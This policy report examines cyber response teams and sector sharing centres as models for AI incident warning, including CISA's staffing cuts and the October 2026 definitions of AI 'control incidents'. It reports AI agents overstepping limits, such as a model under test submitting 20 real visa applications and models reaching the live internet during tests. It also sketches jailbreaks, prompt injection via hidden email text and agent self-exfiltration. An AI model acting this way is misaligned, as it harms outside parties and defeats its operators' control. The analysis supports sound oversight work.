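# Cyber Emergency Response Teams and Information-Sharing Centres as Models for AI Warning

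## What cyber response teams and sharing centres do

Computer security has had warning services for almost forty years. A computer security incident response team (CSIRT, often called a CERT) receives reports of break-ins and other security failures, helps victims deal with them and warns others who may be attacked next. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) does a similar job for firms in one industry, such as banks or power companies, which use it to share what they learn about attacks. Some of these bodies are government offices, some are non-profits, and some belong to their members.

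Several groups are designing warning centres for AI, including the AI-ISAC that the US government's AI Action Plan called for in July 2025. Cyber response teams and sharing centres are the obvious models. How much of them is worth copying depends on what they do in practice. Most of their features began as responses to particular failures.

### The first response team

On 2 November 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, began to spread across the internet. It reached thousands of computers running certain variants of the Unix operating system and overloaded them, so they could not do their normal processing or pass messages along. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response, traces the worm to a graduate student, Robert Morris, who had intended a harmless experiment. Claims Journal (2015), an insurance trade publication,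 reports that it affected about 6,000 computers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimates that about 60,000 were connected at the time, which would mean the worm reached about one in ten.

Computer scientists at universities and research centres stopped the worm in two days of e-mails and phone calls. They could not be sure whether a file on offer was a cure or another virus, or whether the person on the line was really at MIT. It helped a great deal that many of them already knew one another. William Scherlis later described the worm to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, as the moment "when scale overtook trust". He and Stephen Squires had spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the work at Berkeley and MIT, and they did not want to do it again. They wrote to the head of DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that sponsored the internet, and proposed a "National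 Computer Infection Action Team" with staff on duty around the clock. The name was dropped, but on 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research and the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed to start the team in Pittsburgh.

The new body became the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC. The Defense Department announced it on 6 December 1988, and the first call came in that night. According to Slayton and Clarke, the founding charter was based on a handshake, and by the end of the first week the manager, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time.

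CERT/CC was set up to coordinate experts who worked elsewhere. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) argued that computer systems were too varied for any single organisation to keep enough expertise in-house, so the centre would also build a network of contacts: site managers, government officials, people in industry and investigators. The first fifteen months seem to have supported this reasoning. Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the institute's own magazine, reported that the greatest difficulties in an emergency were often in communication and coordination among the affected sites, and only secondarily technical. The magazine had reason to praise the centre's approach, but the early staffing fits the claim. Some of the first staff had no background in computer security. One of them, an electrical engineer named Mark Zajicek, answered the phone, wrote down what callers told him and passed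 it to colleagues who could understand it.

In 1989 a second worm infected computers on DECnet, a separate family of networks. Analysts at different sites examined it independently, and small errors in their analyses hid the fact that they were studying the same program. In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed a common system to share such findings. The system took the name Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992. Because new members could no longer count on knowing the old ones, FIRST wrote down an entry procedure. An existing member had to nominate the applicant, at least two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve, and the applicant had to describe whom it served and how it would keep its communications secure.

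### National teams

CERT/CC had a practical reason to help other countries set up teams, because hackers abroad were attacking American networks. In 1991 two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA computers, and the Danish research network formed a team after the police caught them. Three Australian universities had a similar scare in 1992. They asked their government for money, did not get it, and started AusCERT anyway in March 1993. Japan's team became a non-profit with ministry funding in 1996, the same year that South Korea placed its team inside a new government agency. The teams never had one standard design, even though some, including Japan's and South Korea's, explicitly modelled themselves on CERT/CC.

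Most of the early teams outside the United States served academic networks, and governments took up the idea of a national team later. *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (2021), a guide by the Dutch research organisation TNO, dates this shift to around 2005, when governments began to see that protecting their own networks was not enough. It cites the large cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 as further reasons for the shift.

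*Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), a report from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists 145 states with a national CSIRT as of August 2025. The share of states with one is 96% in Europe, 87% in Asia, 71% in the Americas, 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania. The list records whether a team exists, not how capable it is. Dominioni and Hinkel compiled it from open databases and included government-only teams that also fill the national role. They note that there is no agreed definition of a national CSIRT. Typically it is a team that a government has formally designated as the country's central point for coordinating responses and as the contact for foreign teams. Some teams serve everyone from ministries to the general public, while others serve only some of these groups.

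### Sector centres and CISA

Response teams developed around networks, while the ISACs came out of concern about industries. In the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), usually called PDD-63, President Clinton warned that power, banking, telecommunications and other essential services had become automated and interlinked, which left them open to attack through their computers. Private companies owned some of these systems, and the directive favoured voluntary participation over regulation.

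The directive therefore set up two channels. The FBI was to run a national centre that would issue warnings and investigate crimes. Industry, with government encouragement, was to design and create its own centre, which would gather reports from companies, analyse them, remove sensitive details and pass the results to other companies and the FBI's centre. The directive suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a partial model because it had technical expertise and no regulatory or police role. Companies could then describe their own failures to a centre that had no power to punish them.

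PDD-63 describes a single private centre, but separate centres emerged for each industry because the federal government later asked each critical sector to form its own organisation, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. Some existed as early as 1999. In telecommunications, an existing coordinating body took on the role in early 2000, according to a fact sheet from NSTAC, the president's telecommunications advisory committee. Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001) reports that when nineteen technology firms founded an ISAC for information technology, three others already existed, in banking and finance, telecommunications and electric power. Nextgov counted eight infrastructure sectors, so half of them had a centre more than two and a half years after the directive. The same article mentions that members of Congress were already working on legislation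 to make companies more comfortable with sharing.

Dividing the work by industry makes sense because firms in one sector often face attackers who use the same methods against the same kinds of system, as NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its guide to sharing threat information. An attack that hits one bank is likely to hit another.

The main American government body is now the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA. It was largely an existing body raised to agency status. On 16 November 2018 President Trump signed a law that, in the words of the White House (2018), "redesignates" the Department of Homeland Security's National Protection and Programs Directorate as the new agency. CISA's notice of the change, *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* (2018), describes its task as protecting critical infrastructure from physical and cyber threats together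 with other government bodies and private firms. One unit within CISA has the warning role by statute. The U.S. Code's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center* makes it a civilian federal interface for exchanging threat information across sectors.

### The terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines it as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. Examples include an office router that still accepts the password printed in its manual and a help desk that resets passwords for callers because they sound upset.

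An incident is an event that has harmed or breached a system, its data or people. For example, a thief sends an accounts clerk a fake login page, collects her password and uses her account to redirect a payment. The definition in American law also includes events that "imminently" jeopardise a system, but a separate term, near-miss, is useful for an event that stopped short of an incident and still created a foreseeable risk of one. It would be a near-miss if the clerk typed in her password but a colleague changed it before the thief logged in.

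A threat indicator is a clue that an attack is coming, is under way or has already happened. NIST's examples include the internet address of a computer that attackers control, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, and the subject line of a malicious e-mail. The definition of "cyber threat indicator" in the U.S. Code is broader and also covers descriptions of a vulnerability or of the harm an incident has done.

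CSIRT is a safer general name than CERT, which is a registered trademark of Carnegie Mellon. A typical CSIRT is the university team that a lecturer calls when his account starts sending spam to his students. An ISAC differs mostly in that its members are firms in the same line of business, and they bring indicators and experience as well as emergencies. When one bank passes the subject line of a malicious invoice e-mail to the banking ISAC, the other banks can block the message before anyone opens it. The aim, in the words of NIST's guide, is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". The two types overlap, since some countries have CSIRTs for a single sector, and American law has a looser category, the information sharing and analysis organization, that includes even informal groups.

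### The warning chain

All of these bodies, whatever their name, depend on the same five steps:

1. Someone notices a problem.
2. Someone reports it to a centre.
3. The centre assesses the report.
4. The centre warns those at risk.
5. The recipients act.

Suppose a technician at a small hospital discovers that anyone on the visitors' wi-fi can open patient charts without a password. The fault is in charting software that the hospital bought. As far as she can tell, nobody has abused it, so it is only a vulnerability. Her manager worries that the hospital will look careless, but sends a description of the fault to the national CSIRT the next day.

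An analyst there installs a copy of the software, repeats the trick and calls the manufacturer, which has sold the same version to 200 other hospitals. She asks a few of them to check their records. One finds that somebody at an unfamiliar internet address copied several hundred charts the week before. That makes it an incident, and the address becomes a threat indicator. While the manufacturer spends two days writing a fix, the CSIRT sends the hospitals a private notice through the health sector's ISAC, with the affected version, the address to block and a setting that cuts off the visitors' wi-fi. The public alert goes out with the fix on the third day, and most hospitals install it that afternoon. At one hospital, the notice goes to the inbox of an employee who left in the spring, so its charts remain exposed.

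A failure at any link is enough to leave someone exposed. If each of the five links worked 90% of the time, independently of the rest, a problem would result in a protected recipient only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Perfecting a single link would raise that to about 66%. Real links are not independent, since a delay at one can affect the rest, as when the manager's lost night left everyone after him with a day less.

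The problem in 1988 was easy to notice because machines had stalled, but reports and warnings travelled between acquaintances. CERT/CC replaced this informal system with a phone number that anyone could call and a source of warnings that strangers could learn to trust. The response to the 1989 worm failed at the assessment stage, because several teams each had part of the information and no one compared what they had.

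Some of these links may have to be rebuilt for AI. The hospital case goes well partly because, with ordinary software, the customer can see the fault, the analyst can reproduce it on her own copy, and the other hospitals have something to install. Many AI models run only on their developer's servers, so the developer holds most of the evidence, an outside analyst may not get the same behaviour twice, and a customer who receives a warning may be able to do little except stop using the product.

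Even the first step, noticing a problem, needs work, because people have to know what counts as one. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guide to incident response, gives seven examples of a cybersecurity incident, all of which describe something an attacker does. But an AI agent can break the limits its operator set without any attacker being involved.

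## Deciding which AI events should be reported

A warning centre has to tell people what to report. NIST's glossary defines a security incident as any event that does or could jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, or that violates security or acceptable-use policies. Read literally, the part about policies might include an AI agent that ignores its limits. But the examples in NIST's response guide are all attacks, and CISA also focused on harm to systems when it ran an AI incident exercise for more than 50 experts. SecurityWeek reports that the exercise dealt with incidents that jeopardise the AI system, other systems it enables or creates, or the information stored on them. An agent that works properly but does something nobody asked for is harder to classify.

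### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic told the US government that one of its models had filed visa applications on a live State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic was testing the model and wanted it to fill out a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them and reported no breach of its systems.

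According to PJ Media's opinion article *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), Anthropic's public post did not name the agency that received the practice form, and the State Department supplied the number of applications separately. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), describes a model that submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The two articles may describe the same event or separate ones, but in either case the model went past a point where its operator wanted it to stop.

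The dates conflict too. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, puts 19 of the applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts one in May 2026 and 19 that August, and Hoefer also writes of "May and August". The department heard about most of the forms after roughly two months if the later dates are right, but after more than a year if the earlier ones are. A date field on a standard report form would have settled which dates are correct.

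Anthropic found the forms by reviewing its own transcripts, the logs of what its models did during tests. It began in July with cybersecurity tests in which internet access should have been off, then extended the review to tests that allowed internet access. It first looked for events as serious as the security breaches it had disclosed that summer, and found none. It then searched for milder cases, in which a model had interacted with real websites in ways the company did not intend.

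Anthropic contacted officials on Thursday 8 October and published its report the next day. It called the real-world impact minimal, cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it could rely on its monitoring, and said it was changing how it trains its models. It labels most of the behaviour in the report "persistence", meaning that when a model cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had announced days earlier, spoke of unauthorised and fraudulent use of government systems. The two sides had no agreed name for what had happened, and their terms differ in meaning, since fraud implies an intention to deceive while persistence describes a model trying to finish its work.

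### The October 2026 definitions

A week later, on 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices, which NIST lists as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the title includes "super intelligence" because an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term. NIST presented the document as progress on the July 2025 AI Action Plan's request that it add AI to existing incident-response doctrine.

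National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the two main definitions. A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The limits may be explicit or implicit. A control near-miss falls short of a control incident but carries a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Hoefer adds that an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

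The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cyber incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. Their examples also include control incidents with no cyber element, such as an agent moving machinery without authorisation, writing to outsiders or making a payment.

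"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a web page (a prompt injection), or responds to a secret trigger that someone trained into the model (a backdoor), the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so they are not a control incident. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", in CISA's words, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Companies that only deploy agents may apply them too.

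The agencies want developers to keep far more than a cyber victim usually would:

- the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and intermediate versions from training
- the test environment, with its network logs
- actions the agent attempted and the controls refused
- time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that let investigators reconstruct what the agent did, which tools it used and what reasoning it wrote down

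Humans should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Once a developer has met its legal duties, the agencies ask it to share control incidents and near-misses voluntarily with NIST's AI centre and its NSA counterpart. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised.

Public disclosures fall well short of this. The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 12% of the disclosures revealed the exact model and version, and 24% fully disclosed the root cause. A centre that received reports like these could warn people of an incident, but could seldom tell them whether their own agents were likely to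 cause a similar one.

### How far the cyber comparison holds

Cyber warnings go to many defenders because, like the 200 hospitals, they run copies of the same software and can each install the fix. When an AI model runs on its developer's servers, only the developer can fix it, but many other people are still at risk. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party that was not training or testing such an agent at the time. An AI warning centre would therefore need to tell developers what went wrong in the model or the test, and tell everyone else what to look for in their own logs. When developers publish a model's weights for anyone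 to download, the situation is closer to ordinary software, but nobody can recall the copies.

Ordinary repairs can also fix only part of an AI failure, such as a software flaw or badly configured network that an agent may have used. The behaviour itself calls for retraining the model, limiting it more tightly or withdrawing it. Unlike patching, retraining can reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time, so the agencies advise developers to design recovery to avoid both.

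Withdrawing access to an AI model is quick but blunt. CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports* cites Axios's account that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had got the model to drop its safeguards. Anthropic believed the concern was about Fable 5 and said the order covered all foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *Anthropic in talks with Trump administration to reverse AI model restrictions*. Cybersecurity executives and researchers objected that the restrictions could weaken cyber defence. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* reports that two weeks later the department let some "trusted partners" have Mythos 5. Japan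 AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns more generally that responders who cannot observe why a system acted or contain its abnormal behaviour may fail to grasp how far an incident extends and shut down more than they need to.

The analyst in the hospital example installed the software and repeated the trick. That is often impossible with AI, because a system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants raised this difficulty at a NIST workshop in May 2026. In July tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary products. At that rate,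 an analyst who repeated the test ten times would have about a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. This assumes that she has the same model, tools and test environment, which an outsider rarely does.

The agencies' advice partly avoids this problem. They suggest replaying the record of an incident against the strengthened controls to check that the controls would have caught it. This check is repeatable because the record is the same every time, but it does not show whether the model would try something else.

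A control incident also has no adversary, so there may be no useful threat indicators to pass on. In the visa case, a blocklist could only have listed Anthropic. A useful warning would have described how a practice form failed to load and the model, which had a live internet connection, kept trying. Publishing such a description helps criminals less than publishing an unpatched software flaw, although a report explaining how an agent broke into a system could still help them.

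It may not be clear at first whether there is an adversary. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article by an expert at the identity-security company BeyondTrust, who argues that it is hard to separate instructed from uninstructed actions because responders usually do not know an agent's intention during an incident. They have an account, its permissions and a list of actions. The company sells tools for managing such accounts, but the point seems right. A centre that required reporters to establish the cause first would get reports late.

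### Sorting five events

The definitions are easier to judge against particular events.

| Event | Who directed it | Cyber incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a developer's model | The thief | Yes | No |
| A user talks a model out of its safeguards (a jailbreak) | The user | Not by itself; closer to a vulnerability | No |
| Hidden text in an e-mail redirects an agent (a prompt injection) | Whoever wrote the text | Yes, if it exposes data or systems | No |
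| A criminal has a chatbot write scam e-mails | The criminal | Not at the developer | No |
| A model under test files real visa applications | Nobody | Probably not | Yes, if "significant" |

The theft of model weights is a plain breach of confidentiality that an existing response team would know how to handle. If an agent copied its own weights without instruction, that would be a control incident, and the agencies ask operators to monitor the channels it could use.

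A jailbreak reveals a weakness without necessarily harming anyone, so it resembles the technician's discovery about the patient charts, and a centre could treat it as a vulnerability report. According to Hoefer, the Super Intelligence Force wants to hear about jailbreaks in any case.

In a prompt injection, an assistant might read a supplier's invoice in which hidden white text tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and do so. This is a cyber incident because the company's e-mail has leaked. The Mitiga executive objects that the control definition leaves such events out. There is good reason to separate injections from cases like the visa forms, since the response to an injection is to find the attacker and filter what the agent reads, while the response to the visa forms was to change the model's training and access. But the separation only works if another part of the centre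 handles injections.

The criminal's scam fits neither definition. The chatbot did what its user asked, the developer's systems are intact, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its incident-response guide and is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part B would cover scams like this one.

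The remaining case, the visa applications, involved no hacking. The department processed none of the false forms, which weakens the argument that they damaged the integrity of its records. Anthropic told the model to fill out a form, but not the real one, and the definition of a control incident covers implicit limits. It is less clear whether the event was "significant". Twenty incomplete forms are a small matter, and Anthropic found them in a search for lower-severity cases, but the model repeatedly submitted forms to a live government service. Hoefer thinks the event looks a lot like a control incident, and this seems the better reading. Someone who disagreed could still call it a near-miss.

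### Too narrow or too broad

A centre that accepted only control incidents would hear about one of these five events, and a centre that accepted only cyber incidents would hear about two. The missed events would include the unfamiliar ones, which are the hardest to learn about in other ways.

A high threshold can leave less serious events unreported. When Anthropic searched for events as serious as its earlier breaches, it found none, and if it had stopped there, the visa forms would have stayed in its logs. AI laws that require developers to report also set thresholds, usually tied to serious harm, and twenty unprocessed forms would probably fall below them.

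A broad definition would instead bring in too many reports. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet during cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If a screening tool wrongly flagged just one transcript in a million, it would produce about 481 false alarms alongside the four real cases. If a developer forwarded everything its tools flagged, a serious report could wait for days behind trivial ones. Including incorrect chatbot answers would add even more reports, because such answers are so common.

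Reports of agents exceeding their instructions are still too few to overwhelm a centre. Manifold's ledger lists 59 cases from July 2025 to September 2026, or about four a month. The true number is certainly higher, since the ledger holds only public cases, but a small staff could read several times as many. For now, missing new kinds of failure seems a worse mistake than collecting too many reports, particularly as a centre can narrow its definition once it knows which reports were useless, but cannot recover logs that nobody kept.

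Definitions of reportable events can be less exact if minor events need only short reports. Eurasia Review proposes a short record for each event: the task and tools the agent had, what it did beyond the task, the evidence, how the operator detected and contained it, the effect on others, and the conditions under which work resumed. The record would separate observed behaviour from guesses about the agent's intentions. A developer could complete one for the visa forms in about an hour and keep full investigations for more serious cases. Near-misses need an even lighter rule, because every action that a control blocks might count as one. Monthly counts by type would probably be enough for most of them, with a short record for any that only luck had stopped.

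## Choosing who runs the centre and who pays for it

Developers will send records of embarrassing events only to a centre they trust, and the centre needs money to pay staff to read them. Cyber warning centres have had three main kinds of host: a research centre working under government contract, such as CERT/CC; a government agency, such as CISA; and a body that belongs to its members, such as an ISAC. Since March 2025, an American example of each kind has had funding or staffing problems, and all three received their money through the Department of Homeland Security.

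### A research centre under contract

CERT/CC has no founding law and cannot demand a report, order a repair or fine anyone. It answers to its parent, the Software Engineering Institute, as well as to the university and whoever funds the work. The institute does long-term work for its sponsor, the Defense Department, under an agreement that runs for up to five years before a review. It must act objectively and avoid conflicts of interest, and in return it may see sensitive government and company data that ordinary contractors do not.

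Organisations have good reason to confide in the Software Engineering Institute because it has no power over them, an advantage that PDD-63 recognised when it took the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a partial model. The institute also sells no product that competes with theirs. But a host like this cannot always keep its files from the police. In 2014, researchers at the institute, working on a project funded by the Defense Department, identified users of Tor, a network that hides where people connect from. Federal investigators subpoenaed the results, as a judge in Seattle confirmed in 2016. The research had nothing to do with incident reports, but a developer's lawyer would ask whether a subpoena could reach those too.

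The government also decides how much of the job the centre keeps. In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security set up its own national team, US-CERT, with CERT/CC as a partner, and the national role gradually moved into the government.

CISA pays MITRE, a non-profit that also runs federally funded research centres, to operate the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue. The catalogue gives publicly known software vulnerabilities standard numbers, so that a manufacturer's notice and a hospital's scanning tool refer to the same fault in the same way. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) describes it as the de facto global standard for 25 years. In April 2025 the contract came within hours of lapsing before CISA extended it.

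On 15 April a letter to the catalogue's board became public in which Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, warned that the contract would expire the next day. According to Government Technology, the news spread when a journalist shared a LinkedIn post with a screenshot of the letter. That night CISA used an option to extend the work for 11 months. The Record reports that the contract is worth $57.8 million and now ends on 16 March 2026.

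The catalogue stayed online, and CISA called it a priority. But its users around the world had about a day to prepare for losing it, and they had no say because one US agency paid for it. Barsoum said that CISA had "identified incremental funding", which suggests that nobody had set the money aside. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that rival organisations were already forming to replace the catalogue. A split could have done lasting damage, since the numbers are useful only if everyone uses the same ones. On 21 January 2026, after nine months of uncertainty, the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a CSO magazine article reposted on longform.social.

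An AI warning centre built on this model could reduce the risk fairly cheaply. Its contract could require a year's notice of non-renewal, and a second customer, perhaps another country's government, could pay part of the cost.

### A government agency

CISA's legal position is firmer, because its duties are in the U.S. Code and only Congress can abolish it. PolicyRisk, a policy-reference site, lists sections that give it a planning office for joint defence with private companies and the leadership of a ransomware task force with the FBI. Congress votes its budget each year. Its director, whom the Senate must confirm, answers to the Secretary of Homeland Security and so to the president. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems. Its work with private companies has been mostly voluntary, although CIRCIA, the 2022 incident-reporting law, also requires it to collect compulsory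 reports.

A company that confides in CISA benefits from the agency's ability to warn many others. At a Senate hearing on 19 November 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin recalled that CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July and sent staff out to give briefings, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. The company may also get legal protection under the 2015 sharing law, though Congress let that law lapse in October 2025.

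The company also has to trust whoever holds the presidency. In 2020 Trump fired the agency's first director, Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the security of that year's election. In April 2025 he signed a memorandum that portrayed Krebs as a threat to national security (McKay 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. At the November hearing his nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, said he did not consider the events of 6 January 2021 at the Capitol an attack. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that LoSapio had shown a lack of independence from the White House that disqualified him (CyberScoop, *Dems call CISA nominee 'disqualified' after nomination hearing*). A developer whose model had filed false visa forms might reasonably wonder whether such an agency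 would treat the filings as a fault to fix or as fraud.

Some countries put the centre inside an intelligence service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications. The government funds it from the budget for the intelligence services, and GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary. The NCSC is not a regulator and cannot fine companies. Its analysts can draw on secret intelligence about attackers and work in an organisation used to keeping secrets. However, GCHQ also uses software flaws to spy. It has acknowledged that it sometimes keeps the flaws it finds secret, although it says its starting point is to disclose them. A developer that reported a new way to break into AI systems would have to trust GCHQ to put defence before spying.

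### How CISA lost a third of its staff

The administration argued that CISA should shrink because it had drifted into censorship at the expense of cyber defence. SecurityWeek's *White House Proposal Slashes Half-Billion From CISA Budget* quotes the budget documents' plan to refocus the agency on its core mission "while eliminating weaponization and waste". The administration also wanted to cut CISA from 3,732 positions to 2,649 in the 2026 fiscal year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Congress reduced the budget cut from almost $500 million to around $300 million, McKay reports, but about a third of the staff left anyway through layoffs, buyouts and resignations.

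The closest figure to an official headcount for CISA is around 2,200 people, which Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin gave in mid-2026, according to The Record. Senators heard at the November hearing that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. Together, the figures imply that CISA had about 3,200 employees in January 2025 and has since lost about 31% of them, though the two figures come from different months.

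Reports of the hearing differ on the status of a $385 million budget cut. In *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026), Slotkin appears to treat the cut as if it has already happened. MeriTalk describes it as the administration's proposal for the 2027 fiscal year, which would also eliminate about 867 positions.

The departures affected the staff who deal with outsiders. Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face 'standstill' amid cuts* (2026) singles out the Stakeholder Engagement Division, the part of CISA that works with companies and other partners. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told Axios for *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats are changing and how industry is responding, but that it lacked "the bench strength"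 to do so. In late August 2026 the agency stopped offering six types of free security assessment to infrastructure operators, saying it was eliminating redundant services. Small operators may not consider them redundant. James Lewis, a policy researcher, told McKay about water utilities with a dozen employees, one of whom does cybersecurity in his spare time.

CISA's leadership says the agency is doing its main job. In January 2026, a CISA official told Congress that the agency had triaged over 30,000 incidents in the past year, about 82 a day, and supported more than 4,000 victims, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). This is a real service, but the counts don't show how quickly staff acted or what they had to leave out.

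The administration has since changed course on hiring. On 25 November 2026 the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected to hire over 400 more and was now exempt from the usual hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Mullin had estimated in June that the agency needed about 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. By September about 250 recruits were still waiting for security clearance. The proposal to eliminate 867 positions was still in the 2027 budget, so anyone deciding whether to send CISA sensitive reports would have to guess whether the agency would grow or shrink.

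### CISA and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due by 1 February 2027.

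Trump also wants the force to coordinate government dealings with AI companies, civil society groups and critical infrastructure operators, which overlaps heavily with CISA's job. The next day, Geller (2026) described CISA as "nowhere to be seen" in the project in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Four weeks later, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was still missing from public discussions of the force. Experts thought that without CISA, the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

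The administration has not clearly explained in public why CISA is not on the task force. The White House's 25 November announcement, as reported in the wire story *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* carried by EdexLive, covers both CISA's hiring and the task force but gives no reason for the agency's absence. Mullin had said in mid-2026 that the government wanted CISA to be the leader in cybersecurity. In the same interview, he was asked why the Treasury, and not CISA, had been chosen to run a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

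CISA still has some AI work. The White House (2026) named it among the agencies behind Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found with AI. The Brennan Center notes that an executive order made CISA, the Treasury and the NSA jointly responsible for classified tests of AI models. CISA also helped write the October practices on control incidents. The omission therefore seems limited to the force, which may be the body AI companies hear from most.

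On 23 November Clayton was also put in charge of the White House cyber office until the Senate decides on a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). For now, one official oversees the intelligence agencies, the AI task force and the White House's cyber policy. This is closer to the British arrangement than to the American one of 2018, but Britain has had ten years to persuade companies that they can call the NCSC, while the task force has had two months.

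### A body that belongs to its members

An ISAC can be set up without legislation, typically as a non-profit with a membership agreement. Members fund it through dues and choose its board. It can do little to a member that withholds information except expel it. Members have reason to share information because they face the same attackers and cannot fine one another, but they are often competitors, which gives them reason to hold back.

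An ISAC can operate across borders without a treaty. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Visner (2026) said the Space ISAC is building watch centres abroad, including in Japan and the UK, so that someone is always on duty.

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), the ISAC that came closest to collapse, serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments. A non-profit, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), runs it with guidance from an executive committee and the member organisations. Unusually, members helped guide the centre but did not pay for it, because federal money had supported it since 2005.

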